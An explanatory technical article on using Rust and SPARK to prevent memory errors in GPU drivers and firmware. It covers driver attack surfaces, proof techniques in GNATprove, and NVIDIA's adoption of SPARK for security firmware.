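# Memory-safe and formally verified languages in GPU firmware and drivers

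## GPU software layers, memory errors, and what Rust and SPARK guarantee

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Most large AI models run on GPUs, and several layers of software control each one: libraries inside the AI program, a driver inside the operating system, and firmware, which runs on small processors inside the GPU and is separate from the programs that do the calculations. Vendors have written most of the driver and firmware code in C and C++, where a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker take control of the machine and any model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in the GPU's memory.

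Some engineers are trying to remove such mistakes by switching programming languages. NVIDIA writes some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a subset of Ada whose tools can prove mathematically that a program is free of certain errors. Linux developers are writing GPU drivers in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. The main Rust drivers are Nova, for NVIDIA GPUs, and Asahi, for Apple GPUs. Both languages aim to provide at least memory safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory outside a valid object or after it has freed the object. How much that helps depends on where in the stack a mistake is and who can reach it.

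### One request, from the AI program to the boot ROM

When a server starts up to offer a language model to customers, it requests GPU memory to hold the weights. The request begins in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls NVIDIA's CUDA libraries. These call the user-mode driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the program with only the program's privileges. This layer receives input from the program and, indirectly, from anyone whose prompts or model files the program processes. An attacker who takes over the process can access everything the process can, including the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the weights move into GPU memory at start-up and stay there for as long as the service runs.

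The code that runs on the GPU's own cores has memory bugs too. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes GPU programs as prone to memory-safety and concurrency bugs that static analysis misses. The damage is normally limited to one process because each process has its own GPU page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical locations. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel driver sets up those tables.

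The kernel driver is the part of the operating system that controls the GPU on behalf of applications, and it runs with full privileges. Programs reach it through ioctls, which are numbered calls on a device file. NVIDIA's source code gives the device files a default mode of 0666, which lets every user on the machine read and write them. The security firm Quarkslab found that unprivileged users could call most of the ioctls. NVIDIA intends them for its own libraries, but any program can call them directly.

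An attacker who controls the kernel driver controls the machine, including the GPU page tables, and can therefore access every process's GPU memory, including other customers' model weights. Quarkslab demonstrated one way into the kernel. A missing null-pointer check let an ordinary process crash a driver call halfway through. The crash left behind a pointer to memory that the kernel then freed, and the researchers eventually used this pointer to read and write kernel memory. NVIDIA shipped fixes in October 2025.

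Once the server is running, most of its work skips the kernel driver. *VUDA* (2026) describes how the kernel driver sets up channels in advance and the user-mode driver then submits work to the GPU directly. The user-mode driver writes commands into memory that the GPU can read, adds an entry to a ring buffer and writes to a "doorbell" register. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) describes this sequence for CUDA. A safer kernel driver therefore protects the decisions about who gets which memory, but it does not inspect each command.

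The firmware sits below the kernel driver. NVIDIA GPUs from the Turing generation on contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), a RISC-V processor that does much of what the driver used to do. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reproduces NVIDIA's statement that it split its driver between a part on the host CPU and a part on the GSP. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the firmware files ship with the driver, and GPUs that support them use them by default.

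The kernel driver sends commands through shared memory for the tasks that now run on the GSP. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted this traffic on an NVIDIA H100 and decoded 1,588 types of command. The GSP exchanges messages only with the kernel driver, so an attacker would normally have to compromise the host's kernel first or find a driver call that passes harmful arguments to the GSP.

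An attacker who already controls the kernel of an ordinary machine has little reason to attack the GPU's firmware, because the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's registers and memory over the PCIe bus. Confidential computing gives such an attacker a reason, because it closes the GPU and a protected virtual machine to the host's owner and uses a hardware firewall to block that access. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's register space, the share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02% with confidential computing on.

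The weights still sit in GPU memory as plaintext, protected by access rules that firmware helps to set up and enforce. When the virtual machine's driver requests data, the GSP copies it out of protected memory and encrypts it on the way. An attacker running code on the GSP could presumably copy the data without encrypting it. Jain and colleagues report that most inference runs without confidential computing, so this barrier matters to a minority of deployments today, probably those where a breach would do the most harm.

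A separate security processor, SEC2, is easier to reach because both user-space libraries and the kernel driver can open channels to it. It decrypts incoming data and wipes memory after use. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's patents that it also signs the report used to prove that a GPU is genuine. If so, an attacker who controls SEC2 might also control that report.

The lowest layer is boot code in read-only memory (the boot ROM), which checks the first piece of firmware before it runs. On Ampere and earlier chips, the hardware verifies the signature on the most trusted firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. That firmware has access to almost everything on the chip, and verifies and starts the rest of the firmware. Hopper and Blackwell chips have a dedicated Foundation Security Processor for this. According to the Linux kernel documentation's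 *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the kernel driver sends this processor the address of a firmware image, a hash, a public key, a signature and the location of the boot arguments.

All of that input comes from the host, so anyone who controls the host can send the boot chain any bytes they like. A mistake in parsing them could let unsigned code run, and the attacker would then control everything that starts afterwards. If the mistake is in the boot ROM, NVIDIA cannot patch it in chips it has already sold.

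### Four kinds of memory error

C leaves it to the programmer to keep track of how large each piece of memory is and how long it stays valid. In a buffer overflow, the program goes past the end of the memory it set aside:

```c
char name[16];
memcpy(name, req->name, req->len);   /* the application chose req->len */
```

If `len` is 17 or more, the copy overwrites whatever comes next, which may be another variable or the function's return address. An attacker who chooses those bytes can often steer the program. Reading past the end of the buffer is the same mistake, but it leaks data instead. *Rust for Linux*, a study of driver vulnerabilities by Li, Narayanan and colleagues, gives a GPU example, CVE-2021-42327 (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities). Code in AMD's display driver passed along the size that the user had supplied instead of the size of the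 buffer.

In a use-after-free, the program gives memory back and then goes on using it:

```c
kfree(buf);            /* return the memory to the kernel */
buf->owner = NULL;     /* it may already hold something else */
```

By the second line, the kernel may have given the same memory to another task. An attacker who can control what is placed there can corrupt that data or choose what the stale pointer reads. NVIDIA's Linux driver had a flaw of this kind in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* lists code execution and privilege escalation among the possible effects, and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

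An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation does not fit in the bits reserved for it. For example, a 32-bit multiplication can wrap around to a small number. If the program then allocates a buffer of that size and writes the full amount of data to it, the integer overflow causes a buffer overflow. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes integer overflows and use-after-free flaws in a single NVIDIA security bulletin.

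A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them writes. The outcome depends on timing, which makes such bugs hard to find by testing. In CVE-2020-29661, a case from Li and colleagues, the terminal code in Linux took a lock before changing a shared pointer, but the lock belonged to a different object and so did not protect the pointer. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24191* (2026) describes a related bug in NVIDIA's driver, in which a value changes after the code checks it but before the code uses it.

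### What Rust checks, and what it leaves to the programmer

In Rust, the compiler handles most of this bookkeeping. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value automatically when its owner goes out of scope. A function that passes ownership of a value to another function can no longer access that value. The use-after-free above would not compile in Rust, because the compiler rejects any use of `buf` after `drop(buf)`.

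Code can also borrow a value, which means using it through a reference without owning it. The compiler allows either any number of readers or a single writer at a time, and it rejects a reference that could outlive its value. For data that threads share, Rust has lock types such as `Mutex<T>`, which contain the data they protect. Code can reach the data only through that lock, so the mistake in the terminal code could not arise.

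An index or length is often known only at run time, so the compiler inserts bounds checks for these cases. If `len` is 17, a Rust version of the copy into `name` fails its check and the program panics, which means it stops in a controlled way before the bad write. Linux also builds its Rust code with integer overflow checks, and a failed overflow check causes a panic too.

A panic in a kernel can bring down the whole machine, and Li and colleagues count it as a denial-of-service vulnerability. For the owner of model weights, this is still preferable to a data leak, since the attacker causes an outage but gets no data. A panic still carries some security risk, because the Linux handler for a Rust panic kills the running task without letting it clean up, and Quarkslab's exploit began with a task that died halfway through a driver call.

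A driver can avoid the panic by using `get`, which returns an empty result if an index is out of bounds, and `checked_mul`, which returns one if a multiplication overflows. The driver can then return an ordinary error to the application. Li and colleagues found that the three Rust drivers they examined used checked arithmetic only occasionally.

The compiler cannot check some operations, so programmers write them in unsafe Rust, which is marked code where the programmer must ensure memory safety. *Rust for Linux* (Ojeda, 2021) defines a safe function in the kernel as one that cannot cause undefined behaviour, whatever the caller passes in. Undefined behaviour is an action, such as the memory errors above, after which the language guarantees nothing about what the program does. The paper defines an unsafe function as one with preconditions, and the caller must write an `unsafe` block around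 the call to declare that they hold. The ownership rules still apply inside the block, but the code may also follow raw pointers and call C functions.

A Linux driver needs these operations because it calls C code in the kernel and controls hardware. The developers gather them in the kernel crate, a Rust library that wraps the kernel's C functions in safe interfaces for drivers. Linux kernel documentation's *General Information* describes two layers. A tool generates bindings, which are bare Rust declarations of C functions and types, and people write abstractions on top of them. Drivers should use only the abstractions.

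In practice, Li and colleagues saw drivers call the bindings directly where no abstraction existed yet. In the version of the Asahi driver they counted, 114 of 15,069 lines were unsafe, as were 915 of the 9,428 lines in the kernel crate beneath it. A reviewer looking for memory errors can start with these roughly 1,000 unsafe lines but must also check the safe code, because it can still cause an error by passing a wrong length into an unsafe block.

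### A safe wrapper around one C function

Every driver for a device on the PCI bus, GPUs included, has to register with the kernel. The C function for this is `__pci_register_driver`. In shortened form, adapted from the version that Li and colleagues print, the binding and the safe wrapper look like this (`T` stands for the particular driver):

```rust
// Binding, generated from the C header: unsafe to call.
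fn __pci_register_driver(drv: *mut pci_driver, owner: *mut module,
                         name: *const c_char) -> c_int;

// Kernel crate: safe to call.
fn register(drv: &mut pci_driver, name: &'static CStr,
            owner: &'static ThisModule) -> Result {
    drv.id_table = T::ID_TABLE.as_ref();
    // SAFETY: `drv` points to a valid driver structure.
    to_result(unsafe {
        __pci_register_driver(drv, owner.0, name.as_char_ptr())
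    })
}
```

The C function takes three raw pointers, and a C compiler will accept a null or stale pointer for any of them. The wrapper takes references, which in safe Rust always point to something valid. The `'static` lifetime requires the name to last as long as the program does, because the kernel keeps the pointer to it after the function has returned. The C function reports failure as a negative number, which a caller can ignore. The wrapper turns that number into a `Result`, and the compiler warns if a caller ignores it.

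The kernel keeps the pointer to `drv` after the call returns, but `&mut` guarantees only that the structure is valid during the call. Another part of the crate must keep the structure in place and unregister the driver before freeing it, usually by unregistering it in `Drop`, the clean-up code that Rust runs when an owner goes out of scope. If the wrapper's author gets this wrong, a driver with no unsafe code of its own can have a use-after-free.

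The table of device identifiers is another possible source of error. C code reads the table one entry at a time until it reaches one filled with zeros, so the Rust type that builds the table must always add that entry at the end, although no general rule of Rust requires it.

In the comment marked `SAFETY`, the programmer argues that all this holds. The comment is in plain English, and Li and colleagues point out that no tool checks it. Linux kernel documentation therefore makes the guarantee to drivers only if the abstractions are correct and every unsafe block respects the contract of the operations inside it.

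### SPARK and three strengths of claim

SPARK leaves out the features of Ada that make programs hard to analyse, and it lets programmers write contracts, which are conditions that must hold before or after a procedure runs. Before the program runs, SPARK's tools try to prove that the contracts hold and that no run-time error, such as an out-of-range index, an overflow or a division by zero, can occur on any input the contracts allow. Where a proof fails, the tools point to the line, and the programmer has to correct the code or supply the missing condition.

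Engineers who call a driver or firmware "safe" may mean any of three things, and the copy into the sixteen bytes of `name` shows how they differ. If the code is memory-safe, no value of `len` can make it write outside those sixteen bytes, though a value of 17 may well stop the program. Rust guarantees this for all safe code without extra work from the programmer, provided the unsafe code underneath is correct.

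If the code is proved free of run-time errors, no `len` above 16 reaches the copy, so the stop cannot happen either. This is useful in boot firmware, where a stop can keep the GPU from starting. But the same proof would also succeed for a program that copies the wrong customer's name.

To exclude that, engineers have to prove that the code meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what it should do. For example, a specification might require that the GPU run a firmware image only if it is signed with NVIDIA's key. The weaker claims would not have ruled out CVE-2021-27364, one of the vulnerabilities in the study by Li and colleagues. A storage driver revealed an internal kernel value to any user who requested it because the code did not check for administrator rights. Every memory access was valid and nothing overflowed, so only a specification that defined who may read the value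 would have exposed the missing check. Engineers have to write each specification and prove that the code meets it, which is a good reason to reserve this work for a few critical properties.

A complete proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may omit a necessary requirement. For example, if the specification for secure boot requires a valid signature but doesn't cover version numbers, firmware that meets it can still start an old image that NVIDIA signed and later found to be vulnerable.

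The guarantees from proofs and compilers also depend on memory keeping the values a program stores in it. Lin and colleagues showed that this can fail on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They used Rowhammer, an attack in which rapid, repeated access to some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring cells. With the card's error correction switched off, an unprivileged program gained access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to extract a language model's weights and then took full control of the host.

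No programming language prevents the flipped bits. The step from the GPU to the host, however, relied on a bug in the kernel driver, which used values from memory that the GPU can write without checking them, and so wrote out of bounds inside the kernel. Rust's bounds checks would probably have turned that write into a panic, at least where the access went through safe code.

The guarantee also does not cover code and devices on the other side of an interface. Li and colleagues classify CVE-2023-6238 as a vulnerability that Rust would not have prevented. A user could specify a buffer smaller than the device expected, and the device then wrote past the end of the buffer into kernel memory. A Rust driver also depends on the C kernel it calls and on the firmware. For NVIDIA GPUs, the dependence on firmware is growing. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* explains that much of the stack's complexity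 has moved from the driver into the GSP firmware, which the Rust compiler does not check.

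## How SPARK proves that firmware has no run-time errors

AdaCore develops the SPARK tools, including a proof tool called GNATprove. For each operation that could fail at run time, such as an array access or a division, GNATprove writes a logical formula. If the formula is true for all values of its variables, the operation cannot fail. GNATprove passes the formulas to automatic solvers. This would rarely work on ordinary C or even full Ada, so SPARK allows only a subset of Ada.

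### What SPARK leaves out of Ada

If a program sets `X` to 5 and uses it ten lines later, a tool can assume `X` is still 5 only if nothing has changed it in between. In C, a write through almost any pointer might have changed it. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* lists the SPARK rules that prevent such hidden behavior. SPARK forbids aliasing, where a write to one name changes the value of another. Expressions may not have side effects, except for calls to specially marked functions, which may appear only on the right-hand side of an assignment. SPARK also bans backward `goto` statements, because they create hidden loops, and types for which the compiler inserts calls that are not in the source.

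SPARK's pointers follow ownership and borrowing rules much like Rust's, and GNATprove enforces them. Programmers therefore have to redesign C code that relies on many pointers to the same object. Firmware written in SPARK often needs few pointers, though, because Ada passes an array to a procedure together with its bounds.

The program must also initialise every input before a call and every output before returning. GNATprove checks conversions too, which matters for firmware that reinterprets raw bytes from the host as a structured header. It accepts such a conversion only if it cannot produce an invalid value. For example, it flags a conversion from an integer's bits to a floating-point number, because some bit patterns do not represent a number.

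### Copying a section of a firmware image

Suppose that boot firmware has a 65,536-byte image in memory and must copy one section of it into a 4,096-byte buffer. The offset and length of the section come from a header that the host supplied, so an attacker may have chosen them. A first attempt in SPARK might look like this:

```ada
type U32  is mod 2 ** 32;
type Byte is mod 2 ** 8;
type Image_Buffer   is array (U32 range 0 .. 65_535) of Byte;
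type Section_Buffer is array (U32 range 0 .. 4_095) of Byte;

procedure Copy_Section
  (Image  : in     Image_Buffer;
   Offset : in     U32;
   Length : in     U32;
   Target : in out Section_Buffer)
with
  Pre => Length in 1 .. 4_096
         and then Offset + Length <= 65_536;   --  wrong

--  In the body:
for I in 0 .. Length - 1 loop
   Target (I) := Image (Offset + I);
end loop;
```

`Pre` introduces a precondition, which must hold at every call to the procedure. GNATprove assumes the precondition inside the procedure and tries to prove it at each call. It proves a postcondition inside the procedure, and callers can then rely on it. GNATprove generally does not examine a procedure's body when it analyses a call, so the contracts must contain everything the caller's proof needs.

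Two operations in the loop can fail. For `Target (I)`, GNATprove has to show that `I` is at most 4,095, which follows from the limit on `Length`. For `Image (Offset + I)`, the formula is roughly this:

```text
For all Offset, Length and I from 0 to 2^32 - 1:
  if    1 <= Length <= 4096
  and   (Offset + Length) mod 2^32 <= 65536
  and   I <= Length - 1
  then  (Offset + I) mod 2^32 <= 65535
```

No solver can prove this, because it is false. With an offset of 4,294,967,000 and a length of 400, the sum is 4,294,967,400. 32-bit arithmetic wraps around at 4,294,967,296, so the result is 104, which passes the check. The loop then starts at index 4,294,967,000 of an array that ends at 65,535. On a 64-bit processor, the same code in C would read memory almost 4 GiB past the start of the image. On a 32-bit processor, the address would typically wrap too, and the code would copy the 296 bytes in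 front of the image.

The corrected check subtracts instead of adding:

```ada
Pre => Length in 1 .. 4_096
       and then Offset <= 65_536 - Length
```

The subtraction cannot wrap, because `Length` is at most 4,096. For a length of 400, the largest permitted offset is now 65,136. `I` is at most `Length - 1`, so `Offset + I` is at most 65,535 and the solver can prove the formula. If the image size were a variable, the programmer would also need to check that `Length` does not exceed it, or the subtraction could wrap.

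The code that reads the header must now test this condition before it calls `Copy_Section`. If that code uses the old test instead, GNATprove reports that it cannot prove the precondition at the call.

GNATprove translates SPARK into WhyML, a smaller language with simpler types and control flow, generates formulas from that, and sends them to solvers such as Z3 and Alt-Ergo (Jackson and Schanda, 2023, *The GNATprove tool for SPARK and other similar tools*). Such a solver looks for values that would make the formula false. If it can show that there are none, the formula holds for all 2^96 combinations of `Offset`, `Length` and `I`, without the solver trying each one. According to AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, GNATprove tries one solver after another. It can also split a difficult formula into its parts, or into a separate formula for each path through the code.

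### Signed and wrapping numbers

The faulty addition was in the precondition, but the proof failed at the array access. `U32` is a modular type, so Ada defines its arithmetic to wrap, and AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations* explains that GNATprove therefore does not check it for overflow by default. If `Offset` and `Length` had the signed type `Natural`, which typically runs from 0 to 2,147,483,647, a larger sum would be a run-time error. AdaCore's *Overflow Modes* notes that GNATprove gives contracts the same meaning as at run time, so it would also check the addition in the precondition. It would have to prove that `Offset + Length` is at most 2,147,483,647, and the proof would fail at the faulty `+`.

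With modular types, the mistake can go unnoticed if no later check depends on the result. If `Copy_Section` passed the offset and length to a C function or to a hardware copying engine, there would be no array access in SPARK to check, and the proof could succeed with the wrong precondition. The programmer can prevent this by asking for overflow checks on the type:

```ada
type U32 is mod 2 ** 32
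  with Annotate => (GNATprove, No_Wrap_Around);
```

GNATprove then reports the original `Offset + Length`, while the corrected version still passes.

Firmware often needs modular types for bit masks and registers, but combining modular and signed types makes proofs harder. In the newsgroup discussion *SPARK and integer arithmetic* (2017), a developer explains that some solvers treat modular values as rows of bits and signed values as mathematical integers, and have difficulty with formulas that contain both. An annotation can make every solver treat a modular type as an integer, but it prevents the program from using operations such as shifts and `xor` on that type.

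### Postconditions and loop invariants

So far, the proof would also succeed for a procedure that filled `Target` with zeros. To rule that out, the programmer can add a postcondition:

```ada
Post => (for all K in 0 .. Length - 1 =>
           Target (K) = Image (Offset + K))
```

GNATprove cannot follow each pass through a loop whose length it does not know in advance. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that must hold at the same point in every pass. Here it goes at the end of the loop body:

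```ada
pragma Loop_Invariant
  (for all K in 0 .. I => Target (K) = Image (Offset + K));
```

The proof is by induction. The invariant holds after the first pass, when `I` is 0 and the program has copied the first byte. If it holds after one pass, it also holds after the next, because that pass copies only the next byte into `Target` and leaves the earlier bytes unchanged. After the last pass, `I` equals `Length - 1`, and the invariant is the same as the postcondition.

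The array accesses in `Copy_Section` did not need an invariant, because the loop header already limits `I`. Many other loops need one just to prove that there are no run-time errors. For example, a loop that moves through header entries of varying size needs the invariant that its current position is still inside the image.

### What the programmer does when a proof fails

A proof can fail even when the code is correct. The programmer may have written an incorrect contract, as in the example, or left out a condition that the proof needs. GNATprove's model of the language also has gaps, and a solver can run out of time or be too weak to find the proof.

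GNATprove helps somewhat to tell these apart. *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021) describes how it reports the smallest part of a condition that it could not prove, and often adds a counterexample, which is a path through the code with values for the variables. For `Copy_Section`, a counterexample would be the offset of 4,294,967,000 and length of 400. But counterexamples can mislead. In an example from AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, a function doubles a number, but its postcondition only requires the result to be between −20 and 20. GNATprove then gives a counterexample for the caller that uses a result the function would never return. The code is correct, and the programmer needs to strengthen the postcondition.

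When SPARK cannot prove a condition, AdaCore recommends first testing the program with run-time checks and contracts switched on, to see whether the condition actually fails. The programmer can then look for missing contracts and add intermediate assertions to find where the proof fails. If the condition seems provable, the next step is to give the solvers more time. Solvers are often weak at multiplication and division, which is a problem for firmware that multiplies an entry number by an entry size to find an address. Here the programmer can use a lemma, which is a separately proved fact, or complete the proof by hand in an interactive prover.

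AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* says the tool typically proves 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically. AdaCore sells the tools and does not tie this figure to particular projects. In sample results it published elsewhere, the solvers proved 458 of 474 run-time checks, and people justified the other 16.

To justify a check, a programmer writes an annotation with a reason, and GNATprove stops reporting the check as unproved. `pragma Assume` is more powerful and makes the tool treat a condition as true. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* gives the example of a clock counter that is assumed not to overflow because the device never runs long enough. If a team later reuses that code in a device that stays on for months, the assumption may be false, but the proof will still succeed.

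A wrong justification can also hide other errors. GNATprove analyses each line as if all earlier checks had passed, so it may report a later check as proved only because the program would have stopped at an earlier check that failed.

### Five levels, from stone to platinum

A team can choose how much to prove. AdaCore's *New Guidance for Adoption of SPARK* (2017) introduced five levels, which AdaCore developed with the electronics company Thales after trying SPARK on existing Ada projects in 2016. Each level includes the guarantees of the levels before it.

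| Level | What it establishes | Main cost | Where AdaCore advises using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code follows SPARK's language rules but may still fail at run time | Rewriting code with many pointers or side effects | As a step towards higher levels |
| Bronze | The code never reads uninitialised data, and parameters and global variables do not interfere | Dealing with false alarms; up to an hour of analysis for large programs | As much of the code as possible |
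| Silver | The code has no run-time errors | Precise types, some contracts and loop invariants; up to a few hours of analysis | Critical software, by default |
| Gold | The code also has certain key properties, such as moving only between permitted states | More contracts, written by engineers with experience of proof | Code with specific safety or security requirements |
| Platinum | The code meets its full functional specification | A complete specification and probably manual proofs, which need upkeep | Small parts with the strictest requirements |

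Silver is the important threshold for firmware that parses hostile input, because bronze code can still try to access an array out of bounds. `Copy_Section` needs only the corrected precondition to reach silver. Its postcondition is a step towards gold. GNATprove runs the same way for both levels, and only the contracts differ.

At silver, a team can also remove the run-time checks that Ada normally inserts, which AdaCore estimates add around 10% to running time. In AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, an NVIDIA engineer says he left the checks off after proving his code and found the machine code almost identical to that from C. But if one of the proof's assumptions is false, no check remains to stop a bad access. On a processor with time to spare, keeping the checks where untrusted data enters seems worth the small slowdown.

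### Registers that change by themselves

Normally, GNATprove treats a variable as keeping its value until the program changes it. This is wrong for hardware registers and for memory that the firmware shares with the host. The programmer declares these as volatile, and can describe them with four properties that AdaCore's *Systems Programming* covers:

- `Async_Writers` means that something outside the program can change the value at any time, so two reads in a row may give different results.
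- `Async_Readers` means that something outside can read the value at any time, so even a value that the program overwrites at once may matter.
- `Effective_Reads` means that reading has an effect, as when a read removes an item from a hardware queue.
- `Effective_Writes` means that every write has an effect, even if it repeats the old value.

If the programmer sets none of them, all four apply.

These properties help prevent a common firmware bug, in which the firmware checks a length in shared memory and then reads it again for the copy. The host can change the length between the two reads, as with the NVIDIA driver bug CVE-2026-24191. With `Async_Writers`, the two reads are unrelated unknowns in the formula, so checking one proves nothing about the other. The programmer has to read the length once into a local variable, then check and use that variable.

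SPARK's types can also describe the layout of a register. AdaCore contrasts this with C, where the compiler lets a program write any 32-bit value to a register that has only a 2-bit field.

Adapting existing driver code to SPARK takes work. In AdaCore's *Formal Proof on Device Drivers with SPARK* (2023), the intern Elsa Ferrara describes converting a driver library for a microcontroller. SPARK treats reading a volatile register as a side effect, so she had to rewrite a loop that tested a status bit directly in its condition. SPARK also rejected pointers to these registers. Ferrara replaced them with separate calls for each of two ports and removed a layer that had hidden the differences between devices. She warned that this could be a problem in a larger project because it would multiply the amount of code.

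Even a good register model covers only part of the device's behaviour. A loop that waits for a "ready" bit can pass a silver-level proof even though the bit may never be set. SPARK does not require procedures to finish unless a contract specifies it, so firmware without run-time errors can still hang at boot. GNATprove also assumes by default that a value read from a hardware address is valid for its type. If a 2-bit field has three named states and the hardware returns the fourth bit pattern, the proof no longer applies. The programmer can avoid this by choosing a type in which all four patterns are valid, or by marking the field as potentially invalid and checking it.

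### What else a proof assumes

AdaCore lists more than 35 assumptions that users may need to check by other means. NVIDIA has published a development process for SPARK, and NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* matches the assumptions in AdaCore's 2024 list to reviews, tool settings or design rules.

GNATprove analyses source code, but the chip runs machine code, so the compiler must translate the program correctly. NVIDIA's process requires AdaCore's own compiler, GNAT, and requires GNAT and GNATprove to take their settings from the same project file. GNATprove and its solvers could also contain bugs. According to NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, NVIDIA assesses each tool. When a tool needs qualification, AdaCore qualifies it for the strictest safety level in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the tools work. The processor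 must also execute the instructions correctly, which an attacker with physical access can sometimes prevent.

GNATprove does not check whether the program has enough memory. On a small firmware processor, a stack that grows too large may overwrite other data. NVIDIA forbids heap allocation in procedures that must return and requires a separate check of their stack use.

The contracts must also be correct, and those on C functions need particular care because GNATprove cannot check them against the C code. A wrong postcondition can let a faulty caller pass verification. A contradictory postcondition, such as one requiring a result both below 5 and above 10, is worse. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every check after the call could appear proved. GNATprove has an optional setting that looks for some of these contradictions.

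C code that calls a SPARK procedure has to satisfy its preconditions. If a C function calls `Copy_Section` with an offset of 4,294,967,000, GNATprove will not report an error, because it does not analyze the C code. With run-time checks off, the procedure then reads outside the image just as the C version would. A procedure that receives data from C is safer if it has no precondition on the offset and length and tests them itself, because the proof then covers every value the C code might pass.

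Linked C code shares memory with SPARK code, so a buffer overflow in C can still overwrite SPARK's variables, including an offset that SPARK has already checked. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* states that the process assumes non-Ada software follows SPARK's rules for shared data, and NVIDIA leaves it to the software's architects to ensure this. They can keep the C code small and review it closely, or use hardware protection to keep it from accessing SPARK's memory.

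## NVIDIA's use of SPARK in GPU firmware since 2018

NVIDIA first tried SPARK on its own firmware in the last quarter of 2018. Its software security team wanted to know when it had finished checking a program. Testing could not establish that, because a program can pass every test and still contain an exploitable overflow. According to an AdaCore case study, the team proposed to stop using the C language. Daniel Rohrer, NVIDIA's vice president of software security, called the idea "fairly heretical".

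Marko Mitic leads the adoption of SPARK at NVIDIA and previously led the group that handles vulnerabilities in the company's products. He says that experience motivated his work on SPARK in his biography for *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), a talk he gave with Zabrocki at the hacker conference DEF CON.

### Two programs in three months

NVIDIA chose two existing C programs for the pilot. One ran without an operating system and was a root of trust that several other security processors relied on to authenticate their code. The other ran on a real-time operating system and resized protected regions of memory. Resizing presumably involves the same arithmetic on addresses and lengths as `Copy_Section`, and a sum that wraps around could leave protected memory exposed.

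A small team converted nearly all of both programs to SPARK in three months. It could leave the rest in C because SPARK and C code can be linked into one program. The firmware ran on a custom chip, so the team had to model registers whose reads and writes have side effects. Rohrer said this was generally not the kind of problem AdaCore's tools were best at, but that they worked surprisingly well. NVIDIA showed the results to its safety assessor, who accepted the mixture of SPARK and C and preferred SPARK to C and C++ for safety-critical code, provided the developers had enough training.

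NVIDIA concluded that the gains in security and verification justified the effort of learning the language. AdaCore does not give the size of either program, the number of bugs the team found during the conversion, or the share of checks that GNATprove could prove. Without the program sizes, it is hard to judge whether three months was fast. The team also started from working C programs, so it already had most of the design.

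### From five trained developers to more than fifty

AdaCore and NVIDIA announced NVIDIA's decision to use Ada and SPARK on 5 February 2019. Ochem (2019), in *NVIDIA is joining the Ada and SPARK adopter wave*, wrote that NVIDIA had selected the languages for its next generation of security-critical GPU firmware on RISC-V microcontrollers. The press release, carried in Help Net Security's *AdaCore enhances security-critical firmware with NVIDIA*, described a narrower plan to rewrite "select" firmware, mainly to make it easier to meet ISO 26262. One early target was the security processor in NVIDIA's automotive chips, according to Electronic Design's *Ada and RISC-V Secure Nvidia's Future*.

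When NVIDIA adopted SPARK, it was already replacing the processors that this firmware runs on. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) describes how the company began moving from Falcon, its own older design, to RISC-V in 2016. Each NVIDIA chip now contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, which handle jobs such as power management, video decoding and security. More than 30 different applications run on these cores, and they share one set of boot code, operating system and libraries. Formally verifying a shared component can therefore benefit the whole product range, while a bug in one can expose the whole range to attack.

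NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of 2018 and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022, or about one in five hundred of its more than 25,000 employees. It first trained them through AdaCore's courses and then set up its own. The largest group that AdaCore describes is the GPU Firmware Security team, where 20 engineers were using SPARK for components that start up the GPU, update its firmware and prove its identity. This work follows NIST SP 800-193, US guidelines for firmware that resists tampering and can recover from it.

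### Which components NVIDIA wrote in SPARK, and what it proved

AdaCore reports that NVIDIA demonstrates the absence of run-time errors in its most critical components, and that it goes further "in some cases". AdaCore is less clear about which cases those are:

| Component | What it does | Proof beyond the absence of run-time errors |
|---|---|---|
| Root-of-trust programs | Vouch for the code on other processors | Yes: conformance to specifications, which AdaCore does not describe |
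| Authentication of the firmware image | Checks that the GPU's firmware is genuine and unaltered | Not stated separately |
| Parts of the boot ROM | Start the chip from memory that NVIDIA cannot patch | Not stated separately |
| Secure monitor firmware | Controls access to the most privileged functions | Not stated |
| Parts of an isolation kernel | Keep programs on the same processor apart | Yes: critical parts behave exactly as in a model |

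The isolation kernel is the best-documented case. Cameron Buschardt, the architect of the operating system it belongs to, needed a proof that the critical parts of his code were functionally identical to the matching parts of his model. Such a proof is at least gold level, and perhaps platinum. For the boot and update code, the manager of the GPU Firmware Security team mentions only ruling out faults such as off-by-one errors and overflows, which is silver level. Image authentication and the boot ROM could both count as root-of-trust programs, in which case NVIDIA may have proved more about them than the table shows.

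This gap in the record matters most for image authentication, because code at silver level could run a signature check without overflow and then ignore the result.

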